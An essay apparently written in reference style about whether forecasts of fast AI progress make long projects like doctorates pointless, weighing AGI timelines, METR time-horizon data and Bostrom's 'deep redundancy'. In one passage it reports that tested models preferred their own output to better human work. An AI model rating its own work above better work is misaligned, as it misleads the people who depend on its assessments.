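# Will AI make long-term projects and careers pointless?

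## The claim that AI will make long projects pointless

Some projects, such as a doctorate, a novel, medical training or the first decade of a career, take years to benefit the person who starts them. As artificial intelligence (AI) takes on more of the work of programmers, writers and mathematicians, some people have concluded that such projects are no longer worth starting. They expect that AI will do the same work better before the person finishes, or that the world will have changed so much that the work no longer matters. Others expect the same but conclude that anyone with ambitions should hurry. Critics of both views think that AI will take longer than this, that people will still have work to do, or that a project's worth never depended on anyone needing it.

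Suppose a student has an offer to begin a doctorate on algorithms for diagnosing cancer in autumn 2027 and expects to finish in 2032. *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (Isola, 2026) answers ten doubts raised by doctoral students in AI at MIT, several of which apply to this student. The doubts include how anyone can "embark on a 5 year journey" while the world changes so fast, what use there is in work that "will be done better by an AI next year", and whether someone working on cancer diagnosis should stop if AI is going to cure cancer anyway.

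How much the student should worry depends partly on what kind of AI arrives. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work, though forecasters define it differently and so give different dates. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because AGI is defined by its abilities and transformative AI by its effects, either could arrive some time before the other. For example, hospitals and courts might need a decade to adopt AI that could already do their staff's mental work. Even without either, the student could be in trouble if a system could read scans superbly, even if it could do nothing else.

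Whether AI makes the doctorate pointless also depends on why the student wants it. Something has *instrumental value* if it is valuable for what it brings about, and *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake. The doctorate has instrumental value if it leads to earlier diagnoses for patients or a salary for the student. If the student would want to understand how tumours show up in images even if nothing came of it, that understanding has final value too.

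### Catastrophe, overtaking and redundancy

People who call long projects pointless may be making any of three claims, and they often do not specify which.

One argument is that a catastrophe will come before the project produces its benefits. If AI kills everyone in 2030, a doctoral thesis on cancer diagnosis due after that will never be finished or help a patient. This counts heavily against the doctorate only if the catastrophe is likely and early, and the doctorate's benefits come at the end. It does not depend on whether a machine can diagnose cancer. A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before 2032 reduces the expected value of the finished thesis by a tenth, but it does the same to every alternative whose benefits come as late, so it would rarely settle the choice alone. A nine-in-ten chance would favour almost anything with quicker benefits.

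A separate claim is that AI will *overtake* the project by producing an equally good result more cheaply before the person finishes. Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, makes this argument about doctorates in AI. "Even things like applying AI to robotics will be solved by then," he said, as quoted in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste* (Fore, 2026). He also thinks that law and medicine take so long to study that students may be "throwing away" years. Elon Musk went further in January 2026, predicting that robots would outperform human surgeons within three years, though some experts doubted this timeline, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Going To Medical School Is "Pointless". Here's Why*. *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary* (Saunders, 2026) relays an argument about mathematics from Prakash, who livestreams AI news. A PhD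 is supposed to be an original contribution, and in his view nobody can now promise a first-year student the chance to make one.

These examples do not support the claim equally well. A mathematics thesis consists largely of a result, so if AI finds the result first, the student loses much of what they came for. Medical training produces a person licensed to treat patients, and AI does not match that merely by knowing more medicine. Tarifi's complaint that medical school is outdated and based on memorization is about the curriculum, and it would hold even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. He also suggests that people drawn to AI study something narrower, such as AI for biology, or perhaps take no degree. AI for biology is close to what the student with the cancer algorithms already has in mind.

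Even a thesis that AI does overtake may have been worth writing. Isola points out that next year's better AI might depend on this year's work. He tells the student of cancer diagnosis that if a cure is N years away, good diagnosis saves lives for N years, and the cure may turn out to take 10N. So fast AI progress makes a project pointless only if the project's value lies in a result that arrives late, with little good done along the way. Isola adds that a doctoral student's job is to seek the frontier of knowledge and to move when it moves. That is a fair answer for a doctorate, where the topic can change in the second year, but it is less help to a novelist four years into one book.

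The remaining claim is that human work will become redundant. The student finishes the algorithm and it works, but nobody needed a human to write it. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman considers this possibility, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson introduced as the case where AI spares humanity but "merely" does everything better. In the text that Life & Letters (2026) printed, Lederman's dread does not depend on whether human redundancy comes in two years, 20 or 200. He asks what would become of human values, or at least his own, if machines did all mathematics and all other work.

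That worry assumes that work loses much of its worth once nobody depends on a person to do it, a premise the catastrophe claim doesn't need. Lederman is thinking about a kind of world, so he can leave open when it will arrive. The date matters more to the student, because if patients need the algorithm in 2032, a machine that arrives in 2232 does not make the thesis redundant after the fact.

The claims rest on different premises, so answering one can leave the others unanswered. If engineers learn to make AI reliably safe, the catastrophe claim fails, but the overtaking claim may get stronger because companies would have less reason to hold back capable systems. If progress instead stalls for fifteen years, the student finishes in time, but Lederman's question remains. A convincing proof that understanding is worth having even when it isn't needed would not prevent extinction in 2030, nor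 would it console a student whose purpose was to help patients.

People may conflate these claims because a single experience can suggest several of them. In *模型一代* (roughly "the model generation"; Huxiu, 2026), the journalist Jiang Yifan describes spending five and a half months on an article of 13,080 characters about AI in Chinese universities. Jiang notes that during those months, AI took less than four days to produce a proof of a special case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had troubled mathematicians for nearly a century. The comparison plainly hurt, but no machine overtook Jiang, who interviewed more than thirty people and published the article. Jiang's remark that readers may never finish it is closer to the fear of redundancy.

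Jiang's interviews also contain a fourth reason for leaving a doctorate, which is higher pay elsewhere. A former roommate gave up a PhD in the United States this year for a Silicon Valley job that pays more than a million dollars a year. One doctoral student in AI saw the dropout rate among people nearby rise from 30% to almost 50%, though that is one person's impression of a small circle. For the roommate at least, staying would have meant giving up a very large salary, but that doesn't make the doctorate pointless.

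### The short-window argument

The blogger philosophybear draws the opposite practical conclusion in the undated essay *Live*. It opens with a list of facts about AI. Progress has been rapid for over a decade, and many predictions that it would stall have been wrong. Nobody has convincingly described a distinct class of text questions that AI cannot answer; the problems it fails on are usually harder versions of the ones it solves. Research funding has become enormous, and many cheap improvements remain. Even if AI stopped improving, many writers, artists, musicians and teachers would probably lose their jobs as its use gradually spread, because price matters more than quality for many purposes.

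From there the essay moves to four futures that would not surprise its author, and then to advice. Set out as premises and a conclusion, with two premises supplied that the essay leaves unstated, the *short-window argument* runs like this:

1. AI will probably lead to one of four futures. It devalues creative and intellectual trades and does little else; it kills everyone; it devalues labour and the rich rule; or it devalues labour and common ownership brings a utopia.
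2. In all four, certain kinds of human output stop being necessary, creative work above all. In the strongest case human choices lose most of their power to shape the world.
3. (Unstated) Achievements of these kinds are worth more while people's work is still necessary and their choices still have that power.
4. (Unstated) The time left is short, but long enough to achieve something.
5. Therefore a person with such ambitions should pursue them now.

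The argument is attractive because it gives the same advice to someone who expects utopia and someone who expects extinction, so nobody has to know which future is coming. Its main gap is that the essay gives no date. "Now" is much easier to accept if it means not putting off a novel for another decade than if it means turning down a five-year doctorate for something that will be ready by spring.

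AI would also affect some of these ambitions sooner and more than others. Philosophybear lists heroic, artistic, political, romantic and ethical dreams. A utopia might end the need for professional novelists, but it would hardly stop people from falling in love, and they would have more time for it. In the mildest of the four futures, a political career might lose very little of its point. The argument is strongest for ambitions that aim to supply something other people need or to change how things turn out.

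So the same forecast can support both "pointless" and "urgent", depending on what else a person assumes. Someone who calls a long project pointless must also assume that its value comes at the end, after AI has arrived, and that the years of work count for little in themselves. Calling it urgent requires assuming that the person can finish something before AI arrives and that the result will keep its worth afterwards. Suppose an AI able to do the student's whole thesis arrives in 2030. Both advisers would warn against a plan that delivers only in 2032, but one would tell the student to give up on research, and the other to look for a result that could be ready by 2029. If the same AI arrives in 2045, the thesis is long finished and neither warning applies.

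The argument for urgency is harder to defend if AI causes human extinction. If everyone dies in 2030, a poem finished in 2029 will have no readers after that, so the advice to write it assumes that something can be worth doing even if nothing of it remains. Most people accept this about a holiday but may be less sure about a thesis.

Some people draw a more cautious conclusion from a similar forecast. In *The Personal Implications of AGI Realism*, a writer born in 2004 thinks AGI is more likely than not within a lifetime, with superintelligence, AI that surpasses the smartest humans, soon after. The writer considers whether people who think doom is likely should take more risks because they have little to lose, and decides they shouldn't. As long as there is even a small chance of survival, the writer puts staying alive first, which means driving carefully and staying healthy, and also recommends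 looking after relationships and pursuing what one values intrinsically. Philosophybear fears that people will lose the chance to matter when advanced AI comes, but this writer thinks the most remarkable part may come afterwards. A student who shares this writer's view has little reason to ruin their health by rushing a thesis.

### Balwit's last years of work

In May 2024 Avital Balwit, then 25 and chief of staff to the head of the AI company Anthropic, applied the forecast to her own life. "These next three years might be the last few years that I work," she wrote in *My last three years of work* (Balwit, 2024). She was writing in a personal capacity, according to Aalborg University's course material on the essay. The essay appeared in the magazine Palladium (Royle, 2024, *25-year-old Anthropic employee says she may only have 3 years left*), and its title later changed to *My last five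 years of work*. Three years from publication is May 2027 and five years is May 2029, both before the student's thesis is due.

Balwit expected AI to excel first at online work and eventually to do anything a remote worker can do, but better. She thought the economically important test is whether a model beats the person who would otherwise do the task, who is usually not the best in their field. In 2024 she acknowledged that models were not yet coding long sequences or doing more than fairly basic mathematics. The Navier–Stokes proof in Jiang's article shows that the point about mathematics is now largely out of date.

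She expected some kinds of work to last longer than others. Robotics lagged behind, so electricians, plumbers and hair stylists could count on much more than five years. Regulation would keep people working in medicine and the civil service for longer, though in shrinking numbers. Some customers would still prefer a human in roles such as counsellor, preschool teacher or priest, even where a machine did the job equally well.

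Most of the essay, though, is about whether people could be happy without work. Balwit assumes that a universal basic income or other transfers would meet people's needs, and she thinks they could be happy. The evidence she reviews is mixed. After the Spanish construction industry collapsed, unemployment raised the likelihood of reporting poorer health by about 15% and of reporting a mental disorder by about a third. She suspects that some of this harm comes from lost income and from shame, which would fade if nearly everyone stopped working at the same time. In support, she cites Canadian workers on temporary layoff in April 2020, who reported less distress than people who kept their jobs, although the gap had vanished by May. Men were less depressed after a plant closure than after an individual layoff, as the shame explanation predicts, but the reverse was true of women.

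None of this evidence comes close to testing a lifetime without work. The Canadian layoffs were temporary, and Balwit acknowledges that stress among those workers rose later in the pandemic. She also admits that there are no wellbeing surveys to support her comparison with the early modern landed gentry, who filled their days with hunting, letters and balls. The most useful finding for the student may come from a study she cites, in which people could have too much free time when they spent it alone or unproductively, but not when they spent it socially or productively. If that holds up, a long project could be one of the better ways to live without a job, even if nobody pays for it or needs the result.

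### The main replies

One reply is that AI will advance more slowly than the people quoted above expect. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the median forecast of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, for the full automation of remote work is 2045. By then the student would have finished the thesis and worked for about thirteen years. AI could still overtake a particular thesis topic much sooner, and Lederman's worry would remain.

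Another reply is that human roles will last. Chu (2026), in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, expects governments and companies to value trustworthy people who can keep up with AI systems and direct them. The economist Tyler Cowen expects "a surfeit of meaning" for quite a long time, because people will have to rebuild all their institutions around AI. If they are right, the worries about being overtaken or made redundant are much weaker, but the risk of catastrophe is unchanged.

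The last reply is that a project can be worth doing whether or not anyone needs it, because understanding a disease or writing a good book is valuable in itself for the person who does it. This answers the redundancy claim directly. It also weakens the worry about overtaking, since a student keeps what they have understood even if a machine reaches the result first. But that understanding does not replace the benefit to patients, if that was the student's reason for starting.

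## Estimating when AI could do the project

A student who hears that AI will "soon" do a thesis better cannot plan around that word, because it could mean a 10% or a 90% chance of being overtaken before 2032. Those chances call for quite different plans. To estimate the probability, the student first has to decide which event to forecast.

### Three dates for one project

The *capability date* is when some AI system can do the task, whatever it costs. The *adoption date* is when such systems are cheap and people use them routinely. The *acceptance date*, which could be much later, is when institutions and customers no longer want a human to do the work or take responsibility for it.

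For a discovery, the date when AI first becomes able to make it matters most. Someone has to find a result only once, so a single expensive run at one company can mean that nobody else working on it will be first. Someone still has to give the system the problem. People will do that at once for a famous conjecture, but it may be years before anyone asks how a rare tumour appears on one type of scanner.

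The adoption date matters more if the project is a product. If the student wants to build software for hospitals, a better AI system in a research laboratory does little harm to the project until hospitals can afford the system and connect it to their equipment.

For a job, the date to estimate is the acceptance date. Evidence about capability doesn't settle that date, though people often treat it as if it does. Company heads have changed strategy because of the best-known chart of AI progress, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace.

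The doctorate on cancer diagnosis needs more than one probability because it involves all three dates. The student hopes to find something new, see hospitals use it and make a career of the work.

### From a yearly chance to a chance of finishing first

Let h be the chance that AI overtakes the project in a given year, if it hasn't done so already. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − h. To finish first, the student has to get through all n years of the project, and the chance of that is (1 − h)^n. With h at 15% and a five-year doctorate, this is 0.85 multiplied by itself five times, which leaves 44%. The student would probably be overtaken, even though the odds in any single year are good. (Adding up five lots of 15% would give a 75% chance of being overtaken, which is too high. The right figure is 56%.)

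The table gives the chance of finishing first for other values.

| Yearly chance of being overtaken | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 15% | 85% | 61% | 44% | 20% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |

Halving a project's length helps about as much as halving the yearly chance that AI becomes able to do it. If that chance is 15%, a ten-year project has a 20% chance of being finished before AI could do it. Cutting the project to five years raises this to 44%, while halving the yearly chance instead raises it to 46%.

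The formula also works backwards. Someone who thinks they have about an even chance of being overtaken within five years is assuming a yearly chance of roughly 13%.

The yearly risk h may not be constant, because it may rise as AI improves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from METR's work that AI is already speeding up its own development and that no clear bottleneck stands in the way. Suppose the yearly chances are 2%, 5%, 13%, 25% and 30%, which average 15%. The student then has a 43% chance of finishing a five-year project first, almost the same as with a constant 15%. But a result that could be ready in two years is much safer, with a 93% chance of being finished first, compared with 72% at a constant 15%.

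The other reason is that nobody knows h. Suppose the student thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. The average is still 15%, but the chance of finishing first is now 51%, because compared with a 15% risk, a 5% risk raises that chance by more than a 25% risk lowers it. If two years pass and no AI has overtaken the thesis, the 5% risk becomes more likely, and the student's estimate for the third year should fall from 15% to about 13%. The AI progress the student sees in those two years could easily outweigh that small correction.

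### What forecasters expect, and of what

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, meaning 2028 or 2029, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and he has proposed testing for it by seeing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. He shortened his forecast in an interview with The Wall Street Journal Magazine, though 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that his company still has several technical limits to overcome.

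Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, gave an earlier date for a less capable kind of AI. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to the news site Digg. Legg has used that term for AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. People can't typically write a doctoral thesis on tumour imaging, so a system could meet Legg's definition in 2027 and still be unable to write the student's thesis.

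The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses milestones closer to the student's own field. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an *Automated Coder* as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect the second milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. Such a system could presumably design diagnostic algorithms better than a doctoral student, but it would still need scans from real patients and, for some questions, years of follow-up records.

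These forecasts have moved a good deal within one year. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, partly because new models had done well on METR's tests (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August the group's dates hardly changed. Before November, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The group published its new forecast quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

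Outsiders can't fully check the estimate that prompted the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

Larger groups of experts have tended to give later dates. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) counts OpenAI's September 2026 Navier–Stokes result as such a solution, which would make the median 28 years too late.

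Some of these people have money at stake. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI, and the prospect of AGI in two years helps such companies attract investors and staff. Anthropic, which decided what METR could publish, recently sold shares to the public. METR and the AI Futures Project don't sell AI models, but their work gets more attention when people think powerful AI is close.

AI company leaders have a commercial interest in AI, so their past forecasts are worth checking, and those forecasts hold up fairly well. Todd compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), the public and AI experts had all underestimated it, while the company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months arrived in six to 18, or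 one to three times as long. If that also held over longer periods, which nobody has tested, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or 2028 to 2035. The student's thesis is due in the middle of that range.

### What current systems do on long tasks

METR measures an AI system's *time horizon* with tasks that mostly come from software engineering and AI research. It records how long skilled people take on each task, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and estimates how each system's success rate falls as the human time grows. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured in human time, at which it predicts the system will succeed half the time. A system with a 12-hour horizon has even odds on a task that would take an expert 12 hours, though the system usually finishes much sooner.

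In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Horizons are shorter if the system has to be more reliable. According to Todd, the best horizon at 80% reliability reached three hours in April 2026.

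The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days measured from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024.

A doctorate takes about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, and 12 hours would have to double almost ten times to reach that. If the trend continued that far, counting from Opus 4.6's release in February 2026, it would get there by mid-2028 at the fastest of the three rates, by summer 2029 at the middle one and by spring 2031 at the slowest. All three dates fall before the student's deadline.

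The statistics behind the line are weaker than the precise dates suggest, though perhaps not weak enough to change the conclusion for the student. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that it thought would take people eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for such uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 131 days, a factor of 2.3 makes the date only about five months earlier or later.

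Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early progress may have been easier than it looked. Beyond 30 minutes, equal multiples of task length again added roughly equal difficulty, but nobody has tested this at anything like 10,000 hours.

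The larger doubt is that a thesis may not resemble METR's tasks. Most of those tasks have an answer that a computer can check, and developers can train AI on checkable problems much more easily than on questions such as which research direction to choose. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added for its November 2026 update. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Doctoral students spend a lot of time on judgements of this kind.

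AI companies' records of their own work support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine. When Naam compared benchmark and internal figures for the same models, the benchmark figures were still 33 and 41 times higher. Starting from 12 minutes in autumn 2026 and doubling every 131 days, AI would reach 10,000 hours in about spring 2032, but Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend. The comparison includes little or no data from Anthropic, which may be well ahead of both companies.

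In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of an employee. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

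An average of 82% is close enough to the standard that a student shouldn't count on the gap lasting until 2032. But the weaknesses Hong lists are the ones a supervisor would spend years correcting, and a system that rates its own work above better work would need a capable person to check it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The New York Times reported that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic had over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. An American who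 entered medical school in 2016 and trained as a radiologist would have finished in about 2025, when hospitals were short of radiologists.

Hinton later told The New York Times that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He had given a capability date and drawn a conclusion about jobs from it. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and carry out procedures. Even where software reads a scan well, a hospital needs somebody who is legally responsible for the diagnosis. Radiology is only one profession, and demand for scans was growing, so other jobs may not hold up as well. Still, someone who took Hinton's advice gave up a well-paid career unnecessarily because his date was wrong.

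People have underestimated AI progress just as badly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules and goals players have to work out without instructions. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November ARC Prize had verified a score of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup, and 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Anyone who chose a five-year project in March because AI couldn't handle unfamiliar problems would have lost that reassurance by November.

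Careful forecasters did little better on questions like this. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people guessed. AI had scored 94% by September. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, but within two months thought it was much too low.

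*AI 2027*, however, predicted faster progress than occurred. When Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. Forecasts of AI's wider effects were more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Most forecasters expected AI to help with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. So the recent record gives the student a reason to move the capability date earlier, but much less reason to move the other two by the same amount.

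### An estimate for the student

Suppose the student, having read all this, gives an 80% chance that AI could produce the thesis's main result by 2032. If it can, the student thinks there is a 60% chance that hospitals will routinely use such systems by then. If they do, the student thinks there is a 25% chance that employers will no longer want a person in the job the student hopes for. These numbers are only guesses, but a supervisor or a hospital manager could dispute each one separately.

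Multiplying them gives an 80% chance that AI overtakes the discovery, 48% for the product and 12% for the job. Spread evenly over five years, these come to yearly risks of about 28%, 12% and 2.5%. The discovery figures depend on someone using AI on this particular question, so they are too high if the topic is obscure.

A student who trusts Naam's data might start from 50% instead of 80%, and one who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 might start from 95%. If the other two guesses stay the same, the risk to the discovery ranges from 50% to 95%, while the risk to the job rises only from about 8% to 14%. The date of AGI therefore matters much more to someone who wants to be first with a result than to someone who wants to work in a hospital. That would change if very capable AI also helped hospitals adopt it faster or led regulators to stop requiring a human, because the other two guesses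 would then rise too.

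## Which reasons for a project depend on being needed

An 80% chance that AI makes the discovery first is very bad news for a student who wants above all to be first, but it hardly matters to one who wants to understand how tumours show up in images. The student needs to know which of their reasons for doing the doctorate the forecast weakens before they can use it to decide.

### Testing each reason

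To find out, the student can list every reason for the project and ask what they would lose if a machine could deliver the finished result tomorrow. Common reasons are a useful result, being first, mastering something hard, understanding, enjoyment, income, status and ties to other people. The table compares the doctorate with an amateur's plan to spend ten years learning Schubert's piano sonatas.

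| Reason | Doctorate on cancer diagnosis | Learning the piano |
|---|---|---|
| A useful result | Gone: patients get the algorithm without the student | Little to lose: recordings already supply better playing |
| Being first | Gone | Never a reason |
| Mastering something hard | Remains | Remains |
| Understanding | Remains, except for the thrill of learning what nobody knew | Remains |
| Enjoyment | Remains if the student likes the daily work | Remains |
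| Income | Depends on whether hospitals still hire people | Never a reason |
| Standing | Weaker if it rested on the discovery | Mostly remains |
| Ties to other people | Remain while the laboratory stays open | Remain |

Many people who go into cancer research would rank the useful result far above everything else on the list. If the student does too, the machine removes most of their reason to spend five years on the work. But the patients still get the earlier diagnoses the student wanted for them. Someone who wanted only that should welcome the machine and look for other work, like a volunteer who turns up to fill sandbags and finds the flood wall already built. The student loses something only if they also wanted to be the person who helped. This is the kind of loss that concerns Lederman, and the philosophers Danaher and Nyholm call it an *achievement gap*.

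People still take piano lessons, although machines have played piano music on request since the player piano and the gramophone. An amateur who starts at 35 never expected to play better than the recordings. But whether a project depends on being needed varies with the person as much as with the activity. A conservatory student who hopes to earn a living from concerts has income and standing at stake, while a retired engineer who reads about tumour imaging for pleasure risks very little.

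The list is hard to fill in honestly because some reasons depend on others. The student may enjoy the research partly because it could help someone, and would then enjoy it less if that help were no longer needed. It may help the student to imagine that the answer to the thesis question is in a sealed envelope on the desk. People enjoy crosswords even when the solution is printed on another page. A student who would open the envelope at once and then lose interest in the problem mostly wanted the result.

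The student can then combine the list with the forecasts, which gave an 80% chance of AI overtaking the discovery, 48% for the product and 12% for the job. Suppose the useful result makes up 40% of the case for the doctorate, being first 15%, income 15% and everything else 30%. The expected loss is 0.40 × 48% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.15 × 12%, or about a third of the case. For a student who cares only about the result and being first, weighted 80 to 20, the expected loss is 54%. Understanding and mastery add nothing to the loss because the student keeps them.

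### Deep redundancy

More powerful technology could threaten those reasons too. In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. Human labour would then become obsolete, and the world would become *post-instrumental*, meaning that no practical purpose would require human effort.

According to Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom separates two problems that such progress would bring. *Shallow redundancy* is the loss of jobs. Bostrom considers this relatively superficial because a society could teach people to live well at leisure, with hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation, and he gives historical examples of people who have lived this way. *Deep redundancy* means that people no longer need to make an effort for any practical purpose, even in their free time.

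People without jobs would still have practical reasons to do many things. They would exercise to stay fit, study to gain knowledge, and bring up children so that the children turn out well. Each activity is a means to an end, and Bostrom argues that advanced technology could achieve that end directly. For example, tiny robots could condition a person's body overnight, and AI could edit knowledge and skills into the brain.

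Child-rearing is the hardest of Bostrom's examples to dismiss. *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson's interview with him for The Independent, quotes him on the possibility of a "perfect parent substitute". If one existed, parents who insisted on raising their child themselves might be slightly harming the child, whereas someone who jogs instead of taking the overnight fitness treatment disadvantages only themselves.

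If the amateur pianist would gladly wake up one morning able to play the sonatas without having practised, then practice was only a means to mastery, and mastery, like the useful result, is a reason that a machine can make redundant. If they would refuse, they wanted some of the practice for its own sake. Many learners would probably be glad to skip the scales but hesitate to skip the rest.

None of this gives the student a reason to turn down a doctorate that ends in 2032. Cuthbertson writes that the world Bostrom imagines could be years or millennia away. Bostrom compares the thought experiment to a particle accelerator because it uses extreme conditions to show what people's values consist of. It can help the student see this even if nobody ever builds the robots.

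### Bostrom's five defences

Bostrom sets out five defences against the worry that life in such a world would be empty. They begin with what a person could feel alone and end with what people could do for each other.

The simplest defence is pleasure, since people with such technology could feel extremely good without the damage that drugs do. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, imagines someone walking through the woods at sunrise with the joy of a first child's birth and the excitement Einstein felt on first glimpsing relativity. People could still have this even if every other defence failed. It would seem like cheating to many, because the excitement would not be about anything the walker had discovered.

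The next defence appeals to the texture of experience, or what a person's mind takes in and how richly. With an enhanced mind, someone could spend centuries appreciating great books or the deepest truths of physics without adding to either. Alexander observes that plenty of scholars already live roughly like this, and that nobody thinks their lives are meaningless.

Appreciation can be rather passive, so Bostrom adds activity that people do for its own sake. An example is Alexander's caricature of a British aristocrat, who walks the dog, plays snooker and reads Jane Austen by the fire. He wants the walk itself, so a machine that walked the dog for him would be no use to him.

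People who want difficulty and a chance of failure can adopt an *artificial purpose*, a goal they take up to have something to strive for. Climbing Everest is the standard example. A helicopter could already fly a climber to a great height, but that wouldn't count as climbing, and that rule makes the effort necessary. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined games in much the same way. In Bostrom's utopia, AI could also design challenges to suit each person.

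The last defence is what Bostrom calls *sociocultural entanglement*. Other people's wishes and shared customs can require that a particular person do something. A handmade gift expresses affection in a way that an identical machine-made one doesn't. Other examples are a child's drawing for its parents and honouring a grandmother who hoped her descendants would remember her. *What Will Remain for People to Do* makes a related point about paid work, where customers may care who does the task because they prefer a process without machines or want a human to exercise moral judgement.

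Entanglement is the only one of the five that offers something close to being needed. The pianist has it if a friend wants to play duets with them. The cancer student has less of it, because a patient waiting for a scan result wants the result to be correct and has probably never asked who wrote the algorithm.

Some philosophers think the other four leave out part of what makes a life meaningful. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, as Hammerton reports it, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which people in a post-instrumental world could no longer do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good wouldn't be enough, and develops his own theory on which it can be. Hammerton finds that theory plausible but thinks Bostrom should have defended it against its rivals. He also wants an account of how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning,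 since without one nobody can tell whether the trade is worth making.

### What the reviewers doubt

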